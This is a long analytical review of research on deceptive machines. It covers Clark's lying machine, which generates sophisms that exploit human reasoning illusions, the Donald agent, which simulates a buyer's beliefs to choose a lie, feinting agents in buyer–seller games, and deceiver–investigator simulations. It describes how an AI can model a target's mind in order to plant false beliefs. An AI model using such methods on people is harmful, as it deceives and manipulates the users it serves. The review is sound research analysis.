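Trouche, Johansson and colleagues argue in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Participants in their experiments wrote arguments about reasoning problems and later evaluated what they took to be other people's arguments about the same problems. If graders are usually stricter in this way, they might be a difficult audience for a sophist, which makes it more striking that group C did so much worse than the people who worked alone.

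But group C, unlike group A, also saw a proposed answer. Some graders may have glanced at the answer, found that it matched their first impression and accepted it without following the argument. Group B's results don't rule this out. They show that people did not accept whatever they had to grade, but the handmade arguments were deliberately at odds with the way people tend to reason. Clark could have tested this explanation with a fourth group that saw the machine's answers without its arguments. If that group had made as many mistakes as group C, constructing the arguments carefully would have contributed nothing.

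### Fallacies against valid rebuttals

In the second experiment, participants saw two competing arguments for each problem, one for each possible answer, and had to judge which was correct. The machine wrote one of them and the other was handmade:

| Type of problem | Machine's argument | Handmade argument |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | valid | bad, and unlike the mistakes people tend to make |
| Trick | a sophism | valid, but contrary to the way people tend to reason |

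The mean accuracy gap was 54.8 points, which was again very unlikely to be due to chance (Wilcoxon test, *Z* = 3.66, *p* < 0.001). Participants therefore got at most 45.2% of the trick problems right, less than the 50% expected from guessing, even though they had a valid argument for the right answer in front of them every time. Across both types of problem, they sided with the machine about 77% of the time.

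Participants also agreed more with the machine's arguments than with the handmade ones, and those who agreed more with the machine had larger gaps. Their confidence was high on both types of problem. Clark and Bringsjord infer that participants did not find the trick problems harder and were unaware that anyone was manipulating their biases. The first inference is reasonable, but confidence ratings can't establish the second, since a person may suspect a trick somewhere and still feel sure of each answer.

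Clark and Bringsjord conclude that the machine's sophisms remain persuasive even against valid rebuttals. That is true of the rebuttals they tested, but those were weak because they were designed to go against the way people naturally reason. Participants had to choose between an easy argument for the wrong answer and a difficult one for the right answer. A better rebuttal of the king-ace argument might describe a hand that has no ace and ask the listener to check it against the two statements.

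It is also unclear how much the rebuttals helped, because neither experiment compared people who saw a sophism alone with people who saw the same sophism and a rebuttal. The gap was smaller than group C's 68.3 points, which might mean that some people noticed the valid argument and changed their minds, but the two experiments also had different tasks.

Another problem is that the machine's argument was always on the side that the theory predicted people would take. A participant who ignored the logic and always chose the argument that sounded more like the machine's would get every ordinary problem right and every trick problem wrong, a gap of 100 points. The machine's English is stiff, so participants probably did not prefer it for its elegance, but they may have responded to something else about the writing, such as its length or how methodical it seemed. Having one person rewrite all the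 arguments in the same style would have reduced this concern.

### Whether this was deception

In the 2011 paper, Clark concluded that the experiments "confirm the lying machine's arguments are, in fact, deceptive." This is fair in a narrow sense. The machine could determine that the conclusions of its sophisms did not follow, it presented them as though they did, and many people judged them to be correct. But some people in group C would have made the same mistakes without the machine, which at most reinforced those mistakes. The machine's own effect was the increase in mistakes over group A.

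The false beliefs were also about trivial matters, such as imaginary cards, on which participants had no earlier opinion and nothing to lose by being wrong. When grading, they had no reason to suspect that an argument was meant to mislead them. Their answers and ratings show which argument they accepted while reading it, but not whether they would have remembered the conclusion a week later or acted on it.

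The neutral subject matter helps show that an argument's structure can be enough to persuade people with no stake in the conclusion. But readers of the mask argument would already have firm views about vaccines, and Clark's experiments don't show how readers who dislike its conclusion would respond. Later trials with language models did change beliefs that people actually held.

Neither experiment appears to have a published replication. Clark both designed and tested the machine, which makes an independent replication more desirable. Clark and Bringsjord returned to the subject in 2024, but they relied on the original results and collected no new data.

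### Whether modelling the audience did the work

The experiments tested the machine's theory of how people go wrong much more thoroughly than its record of what a particular audience believes.

People were much more willing to accept the machine's sophisms, which followed errors that mental models theory predicts, than the handmade arguments, which did not. This is evidence that the theory can predict which bad arguments people will accept from others.

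The machine made almost no use of the record of the audience's beliefs, because each problem supplied its own premises and the machine did not have to find out what a particular person believed. The theory described how people in general go wrong, and did not distinguish participants who were good at logic from those who were not. Clark and Bringsjord had originally hoped to predict how individuals would respond, but these experiments did not test that.

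The results also do not show whether the machine needed to do any modelling while it was writing. A much simpler program, such as one that changed "and" to "or," might have produced arguments that people found just as convincing. To find out, Clark would have had to compare the machine's arguments with sophisms from such a program, or with ones that a skilled person had written to exploit the same illusions. The handmade arguments in the first experiment could not serve for this comparison because they were not meant to exploit illusions.

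A richer theory of error would not settle the matter either. In *Naïve epistemics*, Bio and Khemlani (2026) extend the mental models approach to the mistakes people make about what others know and believe, which they attribute to failures in interpreting premises, imagining possibilities and drawing conclusions. A lying machine with this theory might predict when people would misjudge what someone else knows, which could help it lie, but it would still be predicting the mistakes of people in general.

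Testing whether the record of beliefs makes the machine more persuasive would require audiences who believe different things. Suppose one group of car buyers has read that a garage replaced the brakes last month, and another has read that the car has just passed its inspection. The machine would write each group an argument that the brakes are sound, starting from what that group had read. Half of each group would then see their own group's argument, and half would see the other group's. If the record helps, buyers should find their own group's argument more convincing. If both arguments work equally well on everyone, keeping track of beliefs has not made the machine more persuasive.

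## An agent that simulates its target's reasoning before it answers

Clark's experiments hardly used the lying machine's record of its audience's beliefs. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes a program called Donald that relies on such a record for every deceptive answer it gives to another program, Ivan. When Ivan asks a question, Donald works out what Ivan would conclude from each possible answer before giving one.

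In the main example, Donald is a car dealer and Ivan is thinking of buying a BMW. Ivan believes he should buy the car if it is safe, but he doesn't know whether it is. Donald believes the car is unsafe and Ivan shouldn't buy it, but he wants Ivan to believe he should buy it. Ivan asks whether the car is safe.

### What Donald knows about Ivan

Donald and Ivan are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, a design based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people plan. *Large Language Models as Theory of Mind Aware Generative Agents* (2025) describes beliefs as what such an agent knows about the world, desires as its goals and preferences, and intentions as the actions it plans to take to achieve them. Sarkadi and colleagues call their version "BDI-like." It has symbols for beliefs, desires, questions and answers, but none for intentions. The closest thing Donald has to an intention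 is the answer he chooses.

Donald's theory of mind combines stored beliefs about Ivan with a simulation of Ivan's reasoning. In the car example, he stores a single rule:

B_Donald(B_Ivan(safe → buy)).

Donald believes that Ivan believes that Ivan should buy the car if it is safe. To run a simulation, Donald supposes that Ivan has just learned something, adds it to the beliefs he has stored for Ivan and checks what follows. This takes only first-order theory of mind, because the beliefs Donald attributes to Ivan are about cars and not about Donald's own beliefs.

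Sarkadi and colleagues set three preconditions for a deceptive exchange:

- Ivan knows that there is something he doesn't know, which gives him a reason to ask. (They admit that this isn't strictly necessary, since Donald could volunteer the information.)
- Ivan has not already considered the conclusion that Donald wants him to reach. The model gives him no way to weigh a new conclusion against an existing opinion.
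- Donald has a theory of Ivan's mind. Without one, they argue, he could not know what Ivan would infer, so any false belief he caused would be an accident.

The last precondition requires a deceiver to have a theory of mind, so the model can't show whether an agent could deceive without one. It does show how a record of the target's beliefs can determine what a deceiver says. Suppose Ivan buys wrecks for spare parts, and Donald has recorded that Ivan will want the car if it is *unsafe*. Donald's simulation would then give him a reason to tell Ivan that it is unsafe.

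### What the model borrows from research on human deception

The model draws on two theories of how people deceive each other. The first, set out in *Information Manipulation Theory 2* (McCornack, Morrison and colleagues, 2014), describes deception as covertly manipulating information to solve a problem in conversation quickly and efficiently. It makes 11 testable propositions about when people form the intention to deceive, how much mental effort deceiving takes and which kinds of manipulation they use.

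Sarkadi and colleagues take two processes from this theory, both of which came from psychological research on ordinary speech. In *pars pro toto* ("the part for the whole"), a speaker says only enough for the listener to understand the full meaning. In *totum ex parte* ("the whole from the part"), the listener fills in the rest. Donald uses the first process when he says only that the car is safe, and Ivan uses the second when he concludes that he should buy it.

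The other theory is Interpersonal Deception Theory, which David Buller and Judee Burgoon proposed in 1996. It treats deception as an interaction in which people monitor each other and adjust what they do. Sarkadi and colleagues take three factors from it: trust, communicative skill and cognitive load, which is the mental effort a conversation demands. They model Ivan's trust and Donald's skill, but leave cognitive load for future work.

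This omission avoids a dispute between the two theories. According to Information Manipulation Theory 2, lying is not always harder than telling the truth. Burgoon (2015), in *When is Deceptive Message Production More Effortful than Truth-Telling*, agrees that lying can be easier, but describes 13 factors that affect the difficulty, such as preparation and how well the two people know each other. According to Burgoon, McCornack and colleagues attribute all the differences between lying and truth-telling to memory and information processing, which Burgoon calls a "serious overstatement".

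The model leaves out much of what is distinctive about both theories. Under Information Manipulation Theory 2, people may form the intention to deceive while they are speaking or afterwards, but Donald always decides first. People also tend to keep their lies close to the truth. *Deception and Cognitive Load* describes a study in which many participants built their accounts of a driving exam from memories of their own driving lessons, whereas Donald can only say that the car is safe or unsafe. The model also omits the mutual adjustment described by Interpersonal Deception Theory, because Ivan asks only one question and receives one answer.

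*Mapping the Information Flow Within Deceptive Messages* (2026) reports the first formal test of Information Manipulation Theory 2. Morrison and colleagues found that deceptive messages contained falsehoods more often than vagueness, and vagueness more often than irrelevance. The more problematic a piece of information was in its context, the more likely people were to falsify it. This supports the theory as an account of people, but Donald decides whether to lie by estimating his chance of success, regardless of how problematic the truth is.

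### How Donald chooses an answer

Donald goes through his possible answers one at a time:

1. He adds an answer to his record of Ivan's beliefs, as though Ivan had accepted it.
2. He checks whether the conclusion he wants Ivan to reach follows from the enlarged record.
3. If it does, he estimates his chance of success.
4. If the estimate is high enough, he selects that answer.
5. If no answer passes both tests, he chooses at random from the answers that would not lead Ivan to the conclusion.

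In the car example, the only answer left at the last step is the truth. With more answers to choose from, Donald could end up telling a pointless lie, such as that the car is stolen.

Donald never checks whether an answer is true. If he believed that the car was safe and a good buy, the same procedure would lead him to say so. It could also lead him to palter, for example by truthfully saying that the car passed its inspection if Ivan wrongly took that as reason enough to buy it. Sarkadi and colleagues note that lying and deceiving coincide in their example only because of the beliefs they gave the two agents.

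Donald's estimate of success is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

estimated success = trust × skill × confidence.

Trust is how much Ivan trusts Donald's answer, skill is how well Donald can judge that trust, and confidence is how sure Donald is of his record of Ivan's beliefs. A reckless Donald attempts deception if the estimate is at least 0.25, and a cautious one only if it is at least 0.75.

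Ivan also has a trust threshold, which is 0.25 if he is credulous and 0.75 if he is sceptical. He believes an answer if his trust is at least that high, and otherwise believes the opposite of what Donald said. He then draws whatever conclusion follows from his new belief.

### A truthful answer that misleads

Sarkadi and colleagues use abstract symbols to work through a case with a cautious Donald and a sceptical Ivan, in which trust is 0.4 and skill and confidence are both 0.8. The case is easier to follow with the car example.

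Donald first imagines saying that the car is unsafe. Nothing in his record would lead Ivan from there to the conclusion that he should buy it. Donald then imagines saying that it is safe. Together with the stored rule, this would lead Ivan to conclude that he should buy it, so this is the answer that would serve Donald's purpose. His estimated chance of success is

0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256.

That is well below 0.75, so Donald decides not to risk lying and says that the car is unsafe. But Ivan's trust is below his own threshold, so he believes that the car is safe and concludes that he should buy it, which is what Donald wanted.

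If Donald is reckless and the numbers are the same, the result is reversed. The estimate of 0.256 is just over his threshold of 0.25, so he lies and says the car is safe. Ivan disbelieves him again, so he correctly concludes that the car is unsafe. The lie fails because Ivan now has no reason to buy the car.

Sarkadi and colleagues call the cautious case "unintended deception" and consider it their most significant result. They conclude that scepticism can be harmful, because a sceptic may reach the conclusion a deceiver wants without the deceiver doing anything.

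They list the outcomes for every combination of the four profiles. The table below applies their rules with skill and confidence fixed at 0.8. "Misled" means Ivan ends up believing the unsafe car is safe.

| Ivan's trust | Cautious Donald, sceptical Ivan | Cautious Donald, credulous Ivan | Reckless Donald, sceptical Ivan | Reckless Donald, credulous Ivan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | truth disbelieved: misled | truth disbelieved: misled | truth disbelieved: misled | truth disbelieved: misled |
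| 0.25 to 0.39 | truth disbelieved: misled | truth believed | truth disbelieved: misled | truth believed |
| 0.39 to 0.75 | truth disbelieved: misled | truth believed | lie disbelieved | lie believed: misled |
| 0.75 and above | truth believed | truth believed | lie believed: misled | lie believed: misled |

The cautious Donald never lies here, because even complete trust would give him an estimate of only 0.64. The reckless Donald starts lying when trust reaches about 0.39, which gives him an estimate of about 0.25 (0.39 × 0.64).

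The table does not support a general warning against scepticism. A credulous Ivan also rejects the truth if his trust is low enough. When trust is between 0.39 and 0.75, scepticism protects Ivan from a reckless Donald's lie, which a credulous Ivan would believe.

### Distrusting an answer without believing the opposite

Truthful answers mislead Ivan only because he believes the opposite of whatever he distrusts. A more careful buyer who distrusted Donald would remain unsure whether the car was safe. If Ivan did the same, the table would contain no unintended deception, and the lies he now rejects would still fail. His scepticism would leave him with fewer true beliefs but would never give him a false one.

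Sarkadi and colleagues gave Ivan the goal of no longer being ignorant, and he achieves it whether he accepts Donald's answer or believes the opposite. Believing the opposite would make sense if the question were yes-or-no and Ivan were certain that Donald was lying, because the opposite would then have to be true. But if Donald said that the car had had two previous owners and Ivan distrusted him, there would be no single opposite for Ivan to believe.

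The rule is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of trust as a probability. If trust is the probability that Donald's answer is true, a sceptical Ivan whose trust is 0.7 believes the opposite of an answer he thinks is probably true. In the worked example, trust is 0.4, so the opposite has a probability of 0.6. That makes it more likely than not, but a sceptical Ivan would not accept anything Donald told him if its probability were only 0.6.

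People might sometimes react as Ivan does, but finding out would take an experiment. Researchers could make some buyers suspicious of a dealer, have the dealer say that a car is unsafe, and ask the buyers whether they think it is safe, unsafe or impossible to tell. The model predicts that suspicious buyers will say it is safe. It seems more likely that many would say they couldn't tell, or would take the warning seriously because a dealer has little reason to criticize a car he wants to sell. Ivan's trust is a single number for everything Donald says, so Ivan cannot consider which answers would benefit Donald.

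### Where the numbers come from

Sarkadi and colleagues chose the thresholds and the values of trust, skill and confidence themselves. They say they do not model how an agent would calculate these values because that would change the focus of the paper. Their stated aim was to show that deception can be modelled once such values are given. But the outcome of the worked example depends on the exact values. If Ivan's trust were 0.39 instead of 0.4, the reckless Donald's estimate would fall to just under 0.25, so he would tell the truth and Ivan would be misled.

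There is some evidence that liars can sense distrust, as Donald does. In *Interpersonal Deception*, Burgoon, Buller and colleagues had people interview a friend or a stranger who was either lying or telling the truth, and made some of the interviewers suspicious. Participants noticed suspicion and deceit when either was present. But an experiment like this cannot justify setting Donald's skill at 0.8.

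Multiplying the trust estimate by the dealer's skill is questionable. A dealer who reads trust poorly may overestimate it as easily as underestimate it, but in the model poor skill always lowers the estimate. Doubts about the record of Ivan's beliefs lower it in the same way.

The outcome of a lie depends only on whether Ivan's trust reaches his threshold, so the result is not really a probability of success either. In the worked example, Donald gives himself about a 26% chance, but a lie to this sceptical Ivan is certain to fail. Sarkadi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can be inaccurate because it ignores Ivan's profile.

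Donald's estimate is also the same for every lie he might tell. He can use his record to predict what Ivan would infer from an answer, but not whether Ivan would find the answer hard to believe. If two lies would both lead Ivan to buy the car, Donald has no reason to prefer the more plausible one. The students in Oey and colleagues' marble game, by contrast, fitted their lies to what the other player would find plausible.

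### Can deception be unintended?

Sarkadi and colleagues use a mentalist definition of deception, which requires an intention to cause a false belief. The cautious Donald decides against deceiving Ivan and tells him the truth, so under this definition he does not deceive him.

The paper's separate definition of *successful* deception requires that Ivan reach a conclusion that Donald wants him to reach but believes is false. This definition doesn't mention an attempt, and the cautious Donald satisfies it. Taken literally, the two definitions imply that his deception succeeded although he did not deceive anyone.

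It would be clearer to say that Ivan was misled than to use this label. Donald wants Ivan to have the false belief and benefits from it, so this is not quite an ordinary misunderstanding, but wanting something to happen is different from intending to bring it about. A dealer may hand over an honest inspection report and privately hope that the buyer misreads it. If the buyer does, the dealer has not deceived him.

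Sarkadi returned to the subject in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020), saying that models should represent unintended deception because people need to know whether to hold an agent responsible for its actions. Yet Sarkadi also argues that the AI systems behind fake news and deepfakes are not truly deceptive, because the intention to deceive belongs to their users. If a lack of intention rules out those systems, it should also rule out the truthful Donald.

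A slightly different Donald could deliberately mislead Ivan by telling the truth. The current Donald has an estimate of Ivan's trust but uses it only to decide whether a lie is worth the risk. When he simulates Ivan's reasoning, he assumes that Ivan will believe whatever he says. If he instead predicted that Ivan would believe the opposite of an answer he distrusted, he would see that saying "unsafe" would make Ivan want to buy the car. Saying it for that reason would be deception under the paper's definition.

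Sarkadi and colleagues say that this would require a higher order of theory of mind than their model has. That seems unnecessary for the Ivan they describe, because Donald would only need to know Ivan's threshold and predict that Ivan will come to believe the car is safe. This is still a first-order attribution. A higher order would matter if Ivan's distrust depended on his own reasoning about what Donald believed or planned. Sarkadi later studied agents with higher orders of theory of mind in the evolutionary simulations of *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*.

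### What the program demonstrates

Sarkadi and colleagues also implemented their model in Jason, a platform for programming agents. Jason is based on AgentSpeak, a language in which a programmer writes plans for an agent to follow. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) explains that each plan has a goal, conditions that usually concern the agent's beliefs, and a sequence of actions. The agent considers a plan only when it has that plan's goal, and can adopt the plan only if the conditions hold.

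Jason automatically labels each belief with its source. If the dealer tells Ivan that the car is safe, Ivan's program stores the claim together with a note that it came from the dealer. Sarkadi and colleagues added a way to represent what other agents believe, what they don't believe and what they can infer. Donald simulates Ivan's reasoning with a general rule:

`believes(Ag, C) :- believes(Ag, inference(C, P)) & believes(Ag, P)`

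Donald can conclude that an agent believes C if that agent believes P and believes that C follows from P. The rule works for any subject, but the programmer has to supply new decision rules for each new situation.

Four more rules control the conversation. Donald gives the answer that leads to his desired conclusion if he thinks it is likely enough to work, and otherwise answers truthfully. If he doesn't know the truth, he says so, which is an improvement on choosing an answer at random. The other two rules make Ivan store an answer he trusts and the opposite of one he doesn't.

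In the programmed example, a reckless Donald faces a sceptical Ivan, and trust, skill and confidence are all 0.8. Donald's estimate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so he says the BMW is safe. Ivan's trust is above 0.75, so he believes Donald and concludes that he should buy the car.

The program shows that the model is precise enough to run, and that an agent can find a lie by reasoning from explicit beliefs about its target. An earlier car-dealing agent by some of the same researchers could lie, bullshit and deceive, but it assumed complete certainty and did not simulate its target. The new program simulates its target and can act on uncertain estimates.

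It provides no evidence about how well Donald would deceive anyone else. Sarkadi and colleagues wrote both programs and gave Donald an accurate record of the only one of Ivan's beliefs that mattered. They did not test Donald on people, and they present being able to analyse deceptive machines without user studies as an advantage of their method. Checking what follows from the rules doesn't require such studies. But Clark needed human participants to answer the much simpler question of whether people accept the machine's arguments, and testing the claim that scepticism makes people easier to mislead would need them too.

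Donald's beliefs are easy to inspect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a researcher has to know what a language model believes to tell whether it is deceiving strategically or only by reflex. With Donald, the researcher can find an entry in the belief store marking the BMW "not safe" and a message in the outbox telling Ivan it is safe.

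## Agents that reason about each other's reasoning

Ivan never asks why Donald is telling him the car is safe. Real buyers do think about a dealer's motives, and dealers know this, so each side has to allow for the other's reasoning. Researchers call this recursive modelling, because one agent's model of another includes that agent's model of the first.

The computer scientist Nitay Alon became interested in this kind of reasoning at home. In an interview, AIhub's *AI and Theory of Mind* (2026), he recalls asking his four-year-old son whether he wanted television or a bedtime story. The boy suspected that his father was looking for something to threaten to take away, so he reversed his preferences, saying that he really disliked television and that bedtime stories were his favourite.

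### A buyer who hides what she likes

In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (2023), Alon, Schulz, Rosenschein and Dayan study a similar situation as a game between a buyer and a seller:

1. The buyer walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. She gains what the fruit is worth to her, minus the distance.
2. The seller sees which fruit she chose. He knows both distances but not what either fruit is worth to her. He sets a price for each.
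3. The buyer has to buy one of the fruits. She gains its worth minus its price, and the seller gains the price.

The two fruits' distances add up to 10, as do their prices and their values to the buyer. The seller therefore only has to find out how much she likes apples. At first, he considers every value from 0 to 10 equally likely.

Alon and colleagues simulated five agents, each of which assumes that its opponent reasons exactly one step less deeply. (They number the agents from −1 to 3. Counting nested attributions in the usual way gives orders zero to four.)

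| Agent | Order of theory of mind | How the agent reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Naive buyer | zero | takes the better fruit at each stage and ignores the seller |
| Trusting seller | first | assumes a naive buyer and reads her tastes from her choice |
| Feinting buyer | second | assumes a trusting seller and works out what he would charge after each choice |
| Sceptical seller | third | assumes a feinting buyer and allows for her feints |
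| Fourth-order buyer | fourth | assumes a sceptical seller and looks for feints that still work |

Both sellers use Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a preference, given a choice, is proportional to

P(choice | preference) × P(preference).

The trusting and sceptical sellers differ only in the first factor. The trusting seller uses the choices a naive buyer would make, and the sceptical seller uses those a feinting buyer would make.

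Suppose the apple is one step away and the orange is nine steps away, and that apples are worth nothing to the buyer and oranges are worth 10. In the simulations, buyers sometimes pick the worse option at random, but we assume here that they never do, to keep the arithmetic simple.

If she walks to the orange, she gains 10 − 9 = 1. A trusting seller concludes that the orange is worth at least 9 to her and charges just under 9 for it. She buys it and gains about 1 more, for a total of about 2.

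If she walks to the apple instead, she loses 1. The trusting seller concludes only that the apple is worth more than 1 to her. If he charges *m* for the apple and 10 − *m* for the orange, he can expect to take

*m* × (10 − *m*)/9 + (10 − *m*) × (*m* − 1)/9.

This is highest when *m* is 5.25, so the orange costs 4.75. She buys it and gains 5.25, which brings her total to 4.25, more than double what she would have scored without the feint.

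Alon and colleagues also found a subtler feint. When the apple is seven steps away, a naive buyer walks to it if it is worth more than 7 to her, but the feinting buyer does so only if it is worth more than about 7.5. The trusting seller then underestimates how much she likes apples and sells her one at a lower price.

The sceptical seller knows that when the apple is one step away, a feinting buyer will walk to it whichever fruit she prefers. He learns nothing from her choice, so he charges 5 for each fruit. As the nearer fruit gets further away, feinting requires a longer walk, and he begins to raise the price of the fruit she chose, though more slowly than the distance grows. If she walks to the more distant fruit, he takes that as strong evidence that she really wants it.

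If the fourth-order buyer walked to a distant favourite fruit, the sceptical seller would charge far too much for it, so she mostly has to behave like the feinting buyer. She finds small new feints only when the fruits are about equally far away.

### Hiding and misleading

Alon and colleagues measure how much a choice gives away by its *mutual information* with the buyer's preferences, which is the average amount that seeing the choice reduces uncertainty about them. When the fruits are equally far away, a naive buyer's choice shows whether the apple is worth more or less than 5 to her. That halves the possibilities, so it carries one bit of information. With the apple one step away, her choice carries about 0.47 bits on average, and a feinting buyer's carries none. (These figures again leave out the random choices. With them, feinting reduces the information but does not always remove it.)

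The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the seller's beliefs before and after he sees the buyer's choice measures how far those beliefs move. A trusting seller who sees the buyer walk nine steps to the orange narrows his estimate of its worth from between 0 and 10 to between 9 and 10, a change of about 3.3 bits. When the sceptical seller sees her walk one step to the apple, his beliefs do not change.

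Low mutual information shows that the buyer is hiding her tastes, but not that she is deceiving the seller about them. A buyer who chose by tossing a coin would also reveal nothing, without trying to mislead anyone. Alon and colleagues therefore also compare how the buyer chooses with how the seller thinks she chooses. The two differ greatly when the feinting buyer faces the trusting seller, and much less when the fourth-order buyer faces the sceptical seller.

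In the example, the buyer profits mostly by hiding her preference. An honest choice earns her 2 points, and walking to the apple would earn her 4 if the seller learned nothing from it. Misleading him adds only another quarter of a point. Scepticism gains the seller very little because, although he avoids a false belief, he still doesn't know that she would have paid almost 9 for the orange.

### What produced the deception

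Alon and colleagues' buyer only maximises her total payoff from the two stages. She gets no separate reward for causing false beliefs or concealing her tastes. Strouse and colleagues had earlier made concealment part of the goal by rewarding competing agents for keeping the mutual information low.

The buyer plays the game once. Before choosing, she imagines walking to each fruit, simulates what the seller would infer and charge, and picks the option with the higher total. She arrives at the feint by planning, whereas the car-lot program learned by trial and error to call every car safe.

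The naive buyer has the same payoffs and never feints, so the feinting must come from the model of the seller. But the buyer would have no reason to deceive the seller if he could not use what he learned against her. If he had to fix his prices in advance, walking to the apple would lose her points and gain her nothing. Alon and colleagues conclude that deception came from theory of mind together with a conflict of interest. Their simulations varied only the depth of reasoning, so they did not test whether the conflict of interest was necessary, but the argument that it was is simple and convincing.

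The feinting buyer also comes closer to the traditional definition of deception than the car-lot program does. She anticipates that her choice will cause a false belief, and she makes the choice partly for that reason. The false belief is only a means to a lower price, but the woman who lied about her brakes was also trying to create a false belief in order to make a sale.

### How much depth helps

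If a second-order buyer beats a first-order seller, it might seem that more depth is always better. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, tested this by making simulated agents play four competitive games:

- **Rock-paper-scissors.**
- **Elemental rock-paper-scissors**, which has five moves, each of which beats one other.
- **Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock**, which also has five moves, but each beats two others.
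- **Limited Bidding**, in which each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and bids one in each of five rounds. The higher token wins the round, and players can use each token only once.

In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can expect to beat an opponent who plays at random, so an agent can gain an advantage only from regularities in the opponent's play. A zero-order agent expects his opponent to repeat herself. If she has mostly played paper, he plays scissors. A first-order agent considers what his opponent will predict from his own past moves. If he has mostly played paper, he expects her to play scissors, so he plays rock. A second-order agent expects his opponent to reason like a first-order agent. If she has mostly played paper, he thinks she will expect scissors from him and play rock, so he plays paper.

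The agents don't know how deeply their opponents reason. Each keeps a confidence score *c* for every order he can use, and after each round he changes it to

λ + (1 − λ)*c* if that order's prediction was right, and (1 − λ)*c* if it was wrong.

λ is his learning speed, between 0 and 1. At a speed of 0.6, one wrong prediction cuts his confidence from 0.9 to 0.36. A correct prediction raises confidence in a higher order only if the lower orders' predictions were wrong, which makes agents less likely to overestimate their opponents.

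First-order agents clearly beat zero-order ones, and second-order agents generally beat first-order ones, though by a somewhat smaller margin. Third-order agents had only a marginal advantage over second-order ones. In Limited Bidding, where scores ran from −1 to 1, their average lead exceeded 0.1 only against opponents that did not learn. Fourth-order agents gained almost nothing. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the result of a match between a fourth-order and a third-order agent depended mostly on which learned faster.

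De Weerd and colleagues suspected that three moves were too few for deep reasoning to matter, but third-order agents still had only a small advantage with five. They attribute this to the second-order opponent changing strategy so often that the third-order agent struggles to keep up. As the two agents adapt to each other, both work their way up to second-order play, which the second-order agent cannot predict in its opponent. When its predictions fail, it loses confidence in them and falls back to zero-order play. When the third-order agent moves to exploit that, the second-order agent recognises what its opponent is doing and returns to higher-order play.

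Predictability mattered in the lizard-Spock game too, where an opponent often has two equally good replies and may choose either. This made theory of mind less useful, and second-order agents that learned slowly even lost to first-order ones.

De Weerd and colleagues also report that in simple games such as rock-paper-scissors, an agent seems to gain more from remembering its opponent's past moves than from modeling the opponent's mind. In Limited Bidding, however, theory of mind had benefits that memory did not.

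These agents outguess their opponents but do not deceive them. Each plays the best reply to the move it expects, and never loses a game on purpose to mislead its opponent about the next one. The buyer does make such a sacrifice, and its results are similar in that it gains a lot from second-order reasoning and little more from fourth-order. *HARBOR* (2025) found something comparable in auctions between language models, where a bidder with second-order theory of mind did not always make more money.

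People tend not to reason very deeply either. Alon and colleagues cite an estimated average of 1.6 levels. But people can adapt. *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (2017) describes an experiment by de Weerd and colleagues in which people negotiated repeatedly with a program without knowing it was a program. They used second-order theory of mind much more often against a second-order program than against a shallower one. According to the same paper, people do not start using higher orders of theory of mind spontaneously.

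People reasoned more deeply in the Mod game, a version of rock-paper-scissors with more moves, arranged in a circle, in which a player scores by choosing the move one step ahead of another player's. Participants who knew they were playing second- and third-order programs reasoned at up to the fourth order, and their scores improved. A deceiver that reasons deeply may therefore lead its target to do the same.

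### Deceivers and investigators

*An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* introduces Sarkadi's Evolutionary Deception Game, which simulates a whole society adapting in this way. Some agents deceive and others investigate deception, and agents of each kind vary in their order of theory of mind. The simulation tracks which strategies come to dominate under evolutionary pressure.

Investigators dominated deceivers only if they reasoned one order deeper than the deceivers did. This produces an arms race in which, if second-order investigators are catching first-order deceivers, second-order deceivers will have an advantage until third-order investigators appear. The dominant strategies also depended on population size and on social learning, in which agents pick up strategies from one another.

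According to *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026), investigators can use theory of mind to defend against deception only when agents care solely about their own payoffs. Such a deceiver will stop once deception no longer benefits it. If agents instead want to do better than others, deception becomes the best strategy, and a deceiver willing to accept a loss to harm someone else may be impossible to deter.

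Song and colleagues study a related game without theory of mind, in which strategies can also cycle. Deceivers exploit truth-tellers, investigators expose deceivers, and truth-tellers do better than investigators because checking lowers an investigator's payoff. Suppose a successful deception adds 0.5 to a player's payoff, attempting to deceive subtracts 0.4, and checking subtracts 0.25. With no extra penalty for exposure, deceivers then beat truth-tellers by 0.1, investigators beat deceivers by 0.15, and truth-tellers beat investigators by 0.25. This has the same structure as rock-paper-scissors. If attempting to deceive subtracts only 0.1, deceivers beat both of the others and the cycle disappears.

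Adding honest agents to this society can increase deception. In one simulation, Song and colleagues placed agents on a square grid and made 13% of them permanent truth-tellers. About 85% of the remaining agents became deceivers, because they had a steady supply of easy targets. Permanent investigators, by contrast, increased truth-telling.

In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, Alon contrasts the prediction of an arms race with his own finding that too much theory of mind can harm the agent that has it. In the simulations of *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents came to believe that an honest partner was trying to trick them, and lost rewards as a result. These losses are compatible with an arms race, because deeper theory of mind still helps an agent whose opponents really are deceiving it.

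Deeper reasoning also takes more computation. Alon and colleagues estimate that an agent that considers ten possible kinds of opponent and reasons to depth three has to solve 10³ = 1,000 planning problems. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, argue that evolution would not favour unlimited depth even if it required no extra computation. In their model, very sophisticated agents cannot fully exploit simpler ones, and cooperation favours lower levels of reasoning.

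### Why an agent cannot model a deeper reasoner

The trusting seller has, in effect, a list of naive buyers he might be facing, who differ in how much they like apples. When the buyer walks to the apple, the seller shifts probability towards the ones who like apples. He can never conclude that she is feinting, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the possibilities he started with.

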